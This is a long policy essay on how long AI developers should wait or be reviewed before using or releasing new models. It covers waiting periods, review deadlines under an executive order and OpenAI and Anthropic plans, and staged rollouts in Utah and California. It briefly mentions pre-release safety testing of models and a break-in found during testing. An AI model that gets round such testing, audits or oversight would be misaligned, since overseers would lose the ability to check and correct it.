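Under annawang's rule, anything beyond safety testing is a violation, so the auditor only has to check one fairly narrow exception. Amodei's rule is harder to audit because someone must decide whether each job was research on more capable models or safety work, and many jobs are both. A better way to monitor agents on long tasks, for example, might also help engineers train them for long tasks. Dean and Larsen would count anything that improves a model's abilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. That definition would be harder for a company to exploit, but it would prevent some useful safety projects from using the newest models.

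They also suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the "everything else" category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the computing power in that category really went to making models more capable, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one such project (1 − 0.9^30). If the share were 1%, the chance would fall to 26%. An auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description.

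A company could seriously breach a waiting period using little computing power. Running a few copies of a new model takes much less computing power than training one, but those copies could plan experiments for hundreds of older models to carry out. Dean and Larsen think their basic method wouldn't withstand companies that were trying to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size would be acceptable for a cap on computing power but could hide a serious breach of a waiting period.

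AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn, with some trial and error, to tell which activities count as AI research. It would prefer exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to exploit. Another option is to let companies use only a fixed amount of computing power for safety research and require them to publish the results. A company would then have little reason to disguise its most valuable research as safety work, because its competitors could read it.

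Anthropic's 14-day rule has few of these protections. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work, and that the essay doesn't mention anyone who checks the 14 days or publishes a log of the jobs that used the new model. The essay suggests, though, that an outside evaluator could judge which work counts. Amodei also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which Tech Trenches considers a fair description of the 14-day rule. Until someone outside the company can inspect the records, the rule might slow research but can't reassure anyone who doubts Anthropic.

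A legally required wait would move the problem to the regulator. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, who argues that the regulator is the weak point of Amodei's plan because the essay discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who would control it. This criticism applies less to a fixed wait, which leaves officials little to decide, than to the power to extend it. An agency that could add days for one company and not another would need to give reasons, and the company would need somewhere to appeal.

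### Using the time

A developer that must wait a minimum period before launch gains nothing by rushing its tests, so testers can follow up an odd result without delaying the launch. Apollo Research could have used such a period to develop the new experiments it needed for Claude Opus 4.6.

But a waiting period can also pass without anyone learning anything. annawang's proposal assumes that the company spends the days on safety testing, and a hash filed with an auditor can't show that it did. A log like Dean and Larsen's would help here too, by showing how much computing power went into testing each checkpoint, though not whether the tests were any good.

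People also need time to read results, argue about them and decide what to do. Amodei's main argument for the wait is that humans should have a chance to understand a new model before it helps build the next. Even 90 days may be too short for this. METR's second review would have come out more than three weeks after a 90-day wait ended, although a reviewer with a deadline might work faster.

The objection that any length is arbitrary is partly right. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, his company, Anthropic, waits 14, and no calculation in the debate yields a specific figure. The length of the tasks a model will perform gives some guidance, because some faults appear only after a long unbroken run, and running more copies for a shorter time won't reveal them. A 20-day run, for example, wouldn't fit within annawang's opening figure of 10 days or Anthropic's 14.

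annawang therefore expects X to rise, because more capable models have problems that take longer to surface, such as faults in their memory, in very long tasks or in swarms of agents. A legislature could tie the wait to those tasks. If a company planned to let Heron work alone for up to 30 days, for instance, the wait might have to be at least 60, which would leave time for one complete run and a month to study it. A model that only held short conversations could wait less. This would still involve some guesswork, but it would give a reason to change the number as models change.

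### Small changes and fresh clocks

Companies constantly change their models by training them a little further, repairing faults and adapting them to particular jobs, and each change to the weights produces a new hash. A waiting-period rule must specify which changes start a new wait. annawang lists three possible starting points for the wait: the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the one the company eventually uses.

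A waiting period that started at the first checkpoint would be easy to exploit. A company could file Heron's weights in the first week of training, wait out the period while training continued, and deploy the finished model the day it was ready. The testers would have spent the wait studying an early checkpoint that could barely form a sentence.

Starting the wait from the final checkpoint closes that loophole but makes repairs slow. If testers found a fault on day 89 of a 90-day wait, fixing it would mean waiting another 90 days, however small the change. The company could instead use the faulty version the next day. A rule meant to encourage caution would then give the company a reason to leave a known fault in place, and a longer wait would strengthen that reason.

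Similarity between the original and repaired models is the most sensible basis for counting days already served, but someone has to judge it. Counting altered weights would be a poor test, because a repair that changes few of them can still change behaviour a great deal. An auditor could instead ask for the earlier evaluations to be rerun on the repaired model and count the days already served if the results matched, apart from the fault. This would reintroduce some of the judgement that a fixed wait was supposed to avoid. A shorter second wait for repairs would be cruder but easier to check.

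A hash also covers only the weights. A model that has completed its wait as a chatbot can become a very different system when engineers connect it to new tools, give it long-term memory or have a thousand copies work together. None of this changes the hash, so no new wait begins, even though annawang would lengthen the wait for problems that include memory and swarms. The rule could require a company to file a description of the system with the hash, and to file again when it makes a major addition.

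The company could also get around the rule by training an older, approved model on answers that Heron, the waiting model, gave during safety tests. This would pass on some of Heron's ability. Under annawang's rule, this would be a use beyond safety testing, and the retrained model would have new weights, so it would need its own wait if it became substantially more capable. The 14-day rule should also cover this, since it restricts work such as training a better model, but that depends on how Anthropic classifies the training.

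### Rivals that don't wait

A company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that voluntarily waited 60 to 90 days could lose much of its lead. This may explain why Anthropic chose 14 days. In September, Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

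A law that applied to every American company would remove most of this problem within the United States. But Tech Trenches found that Amodei named no bill text, sponsor or committee for the speed limit. It also argues that a smaller company trying to reach the frontier would bear the same burden with much less money. The wait itself is less of a burden for such a company than the paperwork might be, since it can keep using its previous model, and the rule doesn't apply to it until it gets close to the frontier.

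China is harder to deal with because an American law wouldn't bind its companies. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are about six to seven months behind the leading American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They learn from American models' answers, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and sometimes steal secrets. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on American research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

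Gould and Bostock's 126 days are about four months, so a 60-day wait might use up more than half of a six- or seven-month lead if Chinese companies kept up their present speed. AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months, and at the low end of that range the wait would use up all of it. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because they don't account for Chinese companies slowing down when they have less to copy. AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped entirely, Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up.

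A more awkward consequence of the nine-month rule is that American companies could have to do their research with worse models than their Chinese competitors use. If Chinese models are six to seven months behind, the newest of them are about as good as American models of that age, and American companies would have to use models two or three months older still. American companies would keep their advantage in chips, which might well matter more. A wait of 60 or 90 days doesn't create this problem, because it is much shorter than the gap.

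thezvi agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and thinks its lead is larger than Amodei does. AI Futures Project adds that slowing down could even protect the lead, since American companies can't yet defend their models against theft by a foreign government and could use the time to improve their security. If Chinese dominance became imminent, it would have the United States speed up again. The power that Amodei would give an agency is to make the wait longer, so a law that allowed for this case would also need a way to make it shorter.

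## Review periods with a deadline

A review deadline restricts the reviewer, unlike a minimum wait, which restricts the developer. How much protection the deadline gives depends on whether the reviewer can refuse approval and what happens if the review is late.

### Executive Order 14409

The best-known review period is in the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). A summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, describes it as an invitation to submit models for review before public release. The order places the review earlier than that and gives it less force than the word "review" suggests.

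It covers only models above a classified threshold of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it. A model that could help someone design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. A participating developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners.

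Suppose Heron's developer plans to release it to partners on 1 June and to the public on 1 July. The government could have access from 2 May. The order sets no period between the limited release and the public one, so the developer could release Heron to the public on 2 June. Because 30 days of early access is a maximum, giving the government access on 31 May would still fit the order's wording.

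The process is voluntary, so a developer can go ahead without waiting for the 30 days to end. A separate clause prevents officials from using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence or permit for AI models. Agencies must build a benchmark, but they don't have to finish testing a particular model or reach a conclusion about it within the 30 days. A developer that does wait can go ahead on day 31, whatever officials have learned.

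The month could still be useful for fixing software flaws. The order also creates a clearinghouse, run with the AI industry and the operators of critical infrastructure, to find these flaws and coordinate repairs. If Heron can break into a widely used program, officials with early access could get the program fixed before anyone else has Heron. They could do this without the power to block a release, provided they had enough time and the developer cooperated.

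Companies may also find it hard to refuse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the scheme as voluntary in form but notes how much it sets up, including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review window. A company that wants federal contracts, or a say in who gets its model first, has a reason to take part.

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. They finished it in August but did not publish it. The benchmark is also classified, so outsiders can't tell which models qualify, or whether the government had a given model for 30 days or three.

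The government also tests models under agreements between five companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The order gives Commerce only a consulting role, so CAISI, the agency with the most experience of testing models before release, does not decide which models the order covers.

### From 90 days to 30

The draft that circulated in May allowed up to 90 days for review. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that some industry officials pushed for 14 days. Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns about American competitiveness. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".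 Twelve days later, he signed the 30-day version in private.

Accounts disagree about whether the draft would have required companies to take part. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* refers to 90 days of mandatory testing, while IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes the 90 days as voluntary too. If IAPP is right, the argument in May was over how long a voluntary review should last.

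None of these figures seems to be based on an estimate of how long testing takes. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, just enough for the 20 business days that the EU's code recommends if officials get the model on the first day. Fourteen calendar days would have contained only ten working days. A review limited to hacking may need less time than a full evaluation, but outsiders cannot judge this because the benchmark is classified.

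### Two proposals for a law

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a federal law that would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. The requirement would start once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, and it could recommend changes.

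Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer, not CAISI, would decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them. Congress would set a time limit for the review, but OpenAI doesn't suggest how long it should be. If CAISI missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

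"Other constraints", at the end of that list, could include a developer taking three weeks to hand over the right checkpoint. A careful law would pause the review period whenever CAISI was waiting for the developer.

OpenAI's plan has two provisions that partly make up for the missing veto. Developers whose models exceed set levels of ability would face regular outside assessments even when not releasing a model, so assessors could also examine models in internal use. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had never had a recognised safety evaluation. A company that released a model because CAISI missed its deadline might therefore lose government customers until the evaluation was complete, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

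Anthropic (2026) published its own plan, the *Advanced AI Framework*, eight days later. The plan would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator to review it. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, use the developer's most capable models and publish its own view of the risks.

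A government agency could then act on any of four violations:

1. The developer had not completed and published the required documents and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The third violation in Anthropic's plan gives the government grounds to intervene when an evaluation is unfinished, whereas OpenAI's plan lets the developer proceed. Claude Opus 4.6 might be such a case, since Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment after less than two weeks with early checkpoints. But Anthropic doesn't define "sufficient time", and a company could argue that it had given enough because another evaluator had finished.

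The possible penalties are fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. In his essay of the same month, Amodei more bluntly calls for the government to block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards. The framework instead gives legislators several options, because Anthropic thinks how to give an agency this power without letting it overreach is very much open to debate. One option would require the agency to go to court for every penalty. In an emergency, it could impose a temporary block, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

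Anthropic's plan therefore also sets a deadline, but it applies to the government's power to block a model rather than to the evaluator's work. If the court does not act by then, the model goes back on sale.

It is also a weaker pre-release gate than it first appears. A developer would publish its system card when it put the model on general sale, and the evaluator would review a report that might be months old. The agency would often be reading about a model that customers already had, and the ordinary ban would apply to the next model.

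| Scheme | Compulsory? | Time limit on the review | Can the government block a model? | If the review is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | No | Up to 30 days | No | The developer may go ahead |
| OpenAI's plan | Yes, for the most capable models | A period set by Congress | No | The developer may go ahead without penalty |
| Anthropic's plan | Yes, for large developers | None | Yes, under some of the options | The agency may seek fines or a ban |

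### When the evaluator is busy

Khan (2026) reviews OpenAI's plan provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that takes its title from the plan. Khan's main criticism of the deadline is that the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest", because more models get past CAISI as its workload grows.

This happens quickly. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation occupies one team for 20 days, and the deadline is 30 days after a developer submits a model.

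| Models submitted on the same day | Evaluations finished by day 30 | Models released without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |

The teams finish the first two models on day 20 and have only ten days left for the next two. If they instead divided their time equally among six models, each model would get ten days of a team's work, half of what it needs. Busy months are likely, since Google alone released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks this autumn. A developer that expected an awkward result could also choose to submit in a busy month.

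More money would help. Khan reads a draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI. Computing power is a fairly small part of the cost. Hiring is the harder problem, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them far more. Khan would either match the agency's funding to its workload or change what happens when a deadline is missed, for instance by allowing a limited extension.

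Khan also doubts that an evaluation without a veto is a gate, and compares it to a government red team that must publish its findings. Khan finds this workable for most risks, because a company that ignores a published warning will look bad and a court may later make it pay for the harm. Neither consequence helps much with an irreversible catastrophe. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes a similar complaint, that it is unclear what should happen if CAISI finds a model too dangerous to deploy.

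If CAISI finished a late evaluation on day 45, a developer that ran Heron on its own servers could still withdraw it that day, but one that had published the weights could not. OpenAI's plan treats the two cases alike and doesn't specify whether CAISI would complete a late evaluation after release. A law could easily require CAISI to finish the evaluation, and could exclude models with published weights from the default.

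### Why give the reviewer a deadline

Despite these problems, there is a reason to limit the reviewer's time. Without a deadline, an agency that must approve a product can stop it without ever refusing. A company can challenge the reasons for a refusal in court, but an eight-month delay has the same effect on the company and gives it much less to appeal against. An official who wanted to punish a firm for its politics, or to help its rival, would find delay safer than refusal.

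Legislators also have reason to set deadlines because they often know less about a subject than the agency they oversee. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* explains that this means Congress can rarely tell an agency in advance what to decide, but can control its methods and timing more directly. AI is an extreme case, since few members of Congress could set a pass mark for a sabotage evaluation, but any of them could set a 60-day review period.

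A fixed limit also helps companies plan. Heron's developer can book computing power and promise customers a launch month, and a small firm with one product needs this more than Google does. Delay can also hurt the public, since a model that finds software flaws is useful to the people who repair them. Khan accepts part of this case and considers avoiding a single government censor between a company and its release a legitimate aim.

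The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed new drugs faster after Congress set deadlines. Until 1992 it had no time limit for these reviews, and critics complained more about slow approvals than about rejections. A law passed that year set review goals and let the FDA charge drug companies fees. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The deadlines don't explain the whole drop, because the fees also paid for more reviewers. An AI law that set deadlines without providing for staff would leave out the more important part of the FDA's reform.

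### Drug approvals just before the deadline

The best evidence on whether deadlines make reviewers careless also comes from the FDA. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn of Harvard published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared what happened after drugs went on sale, depending on whether they had been approved shortly before their deadlines or at other times. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008) reported that the drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons or to need new labels.

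The FDA objected at once. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency couldn't reproduce the numbers, and that one of its officials said the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline. The agency's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, told reporters that the FDA could always refuse approval and would not approve a drug that wasn't ready, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*.

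That summer Carpenter published corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. KFF Health News summarised them in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. A serious problem here means a withdrawal or a new "black box" warning, the most severe kind on a drug's label.

| | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
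| Original figures | 14% had a serious problem | 3% | about 5.3 |
| Corrected figures | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs | about 3.4 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. The last column follows from the rounded percentages, with no adjustment for differences between the drugs. For the corrected figures:

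(0.15 / 0.85) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.176 / 0.053 ≈ 3.4

The correction removed a good part of the effect but left a large one. That estimate rests on few affected drugs, about 13 of 88 (15%) in one group and about 11 of 226 (5%) in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.5 to almost 8, so the data fit anything from a modest effect to a huge one. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings and said that the FDA had missed many as well. Errors of that size matter because only about two dozen drugs in the study were affected.

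Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first checked whether deadlines changed the timing of decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For urgent drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the chance that a drug still under review would be approved was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. For ordinary drugs, this chance peaked in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after the deadline moved to 10 months. This shift is hard to explain by anything but the deadline.

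They then compared the safety records of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Approval in the last two months before a deadline multiplied the odds of a new black box warning by 3.27 and of a safety withdrawal by 6.92. One possible reason, based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, is that reviewers short of time skimp on the last stage of review, when they settle the label's warnings and the plans for managing the drug's risks.

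The difficulty of the drugs could also explain the pattern. Reviews of drugs that are hard to judge tend to take all the available time, and those drugs may well cause more trouble later regardless of what the reviewers do. Carpenter and colleagues also compared the late approvals with drugs that had reached the same point in their review before deadlines existed, and the pattern held. This is a sensible check, though medicine changed a great deal between the two periods.

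In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered clear errors in the data and added factors that Carpenter and colleagues had left out. They found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had written the agency's reply in 2008, so both sides were by then defending positions they had already taken.

Other researchers have since found a smaller effect. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* covers 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 32% were later withdrawn or given a boxed warning or safety notice. Such events were 1.9 times as frequent among treatments approved near a deadline (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05), but less than half as frequent among treatments reviewed in under 200 days. The second result suggests that speed itself is not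 the danger, though the quickest approvals were probably the easy cases.

Regulators may rush approvals even without a formal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Almost 19% came in December, more than twice the average for other months, although none of these regulators had a year-end quota that the researchers knew of. Approvals also bunched at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of serious harm, including deaths, even after adjusting for disease type and other differences. The researchers concluded that officials like to finish pending work before the new year.

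Cohen and colleagues made a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the rush led to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They couldn't count the patients helped by faster approval, so they couldn't tell whether the rush did more harm than good. But their results suggest that removing the legal deadline from an AI review wouldn't remove the pressure, because if everyone at CAISI knew that Heron was launching on Thursday, they would still try to finish by then.

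Together, the studies make it very likely that deadlines change when reviewers decide, and fairly likely that some of the hurried decisions are worse. For the size of the effect, the later estimate of just under double is more reliable than the early figures.

When the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market, though the agency had promised to decide nine cases in ten on time and risked losing fees if it failed. Under OpenAI's plan, a missed deadline would instead release the unreviewed model to the public. The drug studies measure only the harm from rushed reviews, and releasing models by default would add the harm from unfinished ones. OpenAI's review period would also be much shorter. The FDA had six months to a year for each drug, and its reviewers still seem to have cut corners at the end.

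Carpenter's 2008 study, as quoted in Psychiatric Times, argued that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would make FDA reviews just as efficient without the added risk. Khan recommends a similar approach for CAISI.

### A deadline for using the model

In January 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies' new models be deployable in its own systems within 30 days of their public release. This deadline applies after release, unlike the executive order's 30 days, which limit how long the government may review a model before others get it.

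There is a reasonable case for putting a deadline on review. Military approval of new software can take so long that soldiers end up with models that are several generations old, and an adversary might adopt new models sooner. Once a model is public, thousands of people also begin to find its faults.

But few of those people use it as the military would. No amount of public use would reveal the fault in Browne and Bailey's example, a vision system that works in the desert and fails in the jungle. The Pentagon would have to test for such faults, train operators and connect the model to its own data within a month. If a company released a model every month, the testers would have to start on the next one as soon as they finished the last.

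Some faults also take much longer than a month to find. Under the Pentagon's rule, Claude Opus 4.6 would have had to be ready by 7 March 2026. A military that met that deadline could have been using the model for five months before Anthropic discovered the break-in from its January testing.

The executive order could ease this problem by giving military testers time to prepare. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and a developer that cooperated fully would give it access a month before any trusted partner and longer before the public. However, the order lets companies set conditions on how the government uses a model it receives early. Because the NSA's benchmark measures hacking, it would do little to show whether the model follows orders or can detect its own errors.

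## Widening access in steps

The Pentagon's rule would take a model from public release to military use in one step, with a month for testing. Regulators can instead set several gates, each allowing slightly wider access, and use a system's record at one stage to decide whether to admit it to the next. Utah already does this with software that prescribes drugs, and California with driverless cars. Both states mostly measure progress in cases or miles instead of days.

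### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-written acne prescriptions to patients in Utah. Patients scan their faces with an app and fill in a medical history. The software scores the acne, picks a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the state set aside its law requiring a licensed prescriber, and the pilot covers eight creams and gels but no pills.

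Physicians check the software's work in three stages:

1. For at least the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For about the next 400, the software sends prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards.
3. After roughly 500 patients, physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10%.

The patient counts come from HealthDay, which lists 400 patients for the second stage, though KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* lists about 500. The other details come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

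To advance, the software must treat 100 patients, agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", which are rules that make it turn a patient away or pass them to a person, for instance because the patient is pregnant or under 18. The office describes its pilots as advancing "on evidence, not on schedule", but there is also a minimum wait. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already* reported that the agreement sets a first stage of four weeks. The wait is sensible because an online product might attract 100 patients in a day, before any of them had used a cream long enough to react badly to it.

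If a patient suffers a severe reaction, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and the pilot goes back to having physicians approve every prescription.

An agreement rate depends on what counts as agreement. In another Utah pilot, software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctronic would fail the acne pilot's 95% rule on the first figure and pass on the second, so the regulator has to define agreement before seeing the results.

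### What 100 and 500 patients can show

Finding no serious errors in 100 patients suggests, by the rule of three, that the error rate is below 3%. Finding none in 500 suggests that it is below 0.6%. The same arithmetic gives the chance of at least one error occurring at a given error rate.

| How often the software makes the error | Chance it occurs in the first 100 patients | Chance it occurs in the first 500 |
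|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 87% | More than 99% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The first stage is good at catching software that is often wrong, but less good at separating fairly good software from very good software. If physicians would disagree with 8% of a program's prescriptions in the long run, the program still has about an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 cases. If they would disagree with only 4%, it should pass but has about a 21% chance of failing. The state's office refers to "hundreds of cases" before a pilot can advance, and a larger sample would make both mistakes less likely.

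The software could satisfy the rule about hard stops without ever being used on a patient who needs one. If 1 applicant in 100 has a condition that should trigger a hard stop, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 patients has such a condition. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tried the software on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Testers can include as many difficult patients as they want in a test set like that, so it is a better place to check the hard stops than the first month of real use.

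After the 500th patient, rare errors can go unnoticed for some time. Suppose the app treats 2,000 patients a month and makes a particular error once in 1,000, so that two patients a month get the wrong prescription. If physicians check 200 prescriptions a month, they take five months on average to find an example, and by then about ten patients have been given a wrong prescription.

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that in schemes like this, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is a fair description, although the number of reviews need not fall. In the example, physicians check more prescriptions each month than the minimum for the whole first stage, but they now find errors after the patient has received the drug. This is tolerable for acne creams, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients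 will notice and complain about. It would be much harder to justify for a pill that damaged the liver without causing symptoms. The state's office is also less willing to test a use if its errors would be hard to undo.

A single count can also combine cases that have little in common. Doctronic's pilot began with 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, and was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. If one group of drugs made up 2% of renewals, physicians would have seen only about five renewals from that group by then. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group and has removed two drugs from the list. The medical licensing board had protested about the pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the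 board's 14 members signed a letter in April.

The size of each step matters too. Suppose a stage ends after *n* uses without a serious failure, so that the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. If the next stage allows *k* times as many uses, the expected number of failures in it is below:

*kn* × 3/*n* = 3*k*

The number of serious errors compatible with a clean stage depends only on how many times larger the next stage is. Utah's second stage is about four times the size of its first, so a first stage with no serious errors is compatible with up to 12 in the second. If the app then grew from 500 patients to 50,000, a clean record among the first 500 would be compatible with up to 300. A cautious regulator would add intermediate stages or keep the sample large while the app grew.

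### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages. A company first tests its vehicles with a safety driver at the wheel, then without one, and only then can apply to offer a commercial service. To extend an existing permit, for instance to new conditions, it must complete more test miles, which the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* specifies.

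| Requirement | Light vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Extending a commercial permit | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

At each of the first two stages, a truck company can drive up to 400,000 of the required miles in other states. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles per stage, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

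These thresholds are set in miles rather than months. If each car drives 100 miles a day, a company with 100 cars can complete 50,000 miles in five days, while one with five cars needs 100 days. The larger company's engineers would have much less time to study what happened on the road before they applied for the next permit.

The miles only entitle a company to apply. It must also submit a safety case and records of crashes and hard braking from the previous year. The department can consult outside experts, and it can revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk". Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules do not define this term. This leaves a lot to the department's judgement, but the mileage alone would be a poor basis for a decision. On American roads, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven.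 By the rule of three, a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to support the claim that its cars' death rate is no higher.

Test miles may also include very few of the situations that matter. The rules require companies to test in all the conditions where they intend to operate, but a car can drive a long way on a freeway without meeting roadworks. If it met a closed section once every 5,000 miles, it would meet ten in 50,000 miles. Handling all ten correctly would show only that it probably fails less than 26% of the time. California could deal with this as Utah did with Doctronic's drugs, by requiring a minimum number of encounters with each important hazard.

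### Taking a permission back

Waymo, Google's sister company, began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It paused the service in May 2026 after several cars drove into construction zones, recalled thousands of vehicles in June, and returned to the freeways in July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco.

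On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, although nobody had been hurt. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an imminent hazard as a condition substantially likely to cause severe injury if the cars keep driving until an investigation is complete. The department could therefore act within a week, before anyone had established exactly why the cars had failed.

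Getting the permission back takes much more evidence than withdrawing it. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. This asymmetry is reasonable because an unnecessary ban delays passengers and loses Waymo some money, whereas a car that drives into a road crew could kill someone. Waymo's repairs after the incidents in May also hadn't been enough, so the department had good reason to ask for proof.

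The ban was also narrow. Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on city streets, and the company planned to keep testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. In effect, Waymo went back to the first stage for freeways only. The new rules let the DMV restrict a company's locations, speed, weather conditions or fleet size without suspending its whole service. A regulator that could only shut down the whole service might have waited for an injury before acting.

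### The release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic widened access to Mythos, its model with unusual hacking abilities, in stages. Staff began using the first version on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Notes. In April, the company gave it to roughly 50 partners under Project Glasswing, and on 2 June it expanded the group to about 200. The public still had no access in late June, four months after staff began using it.

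The growth from 50 partners to 200 was a fourfold step, about the same as Utah's. A public release would be a far larger step, and by the 3*k* formula, even a long record without failures among partners would be compatible with many failures among the public.

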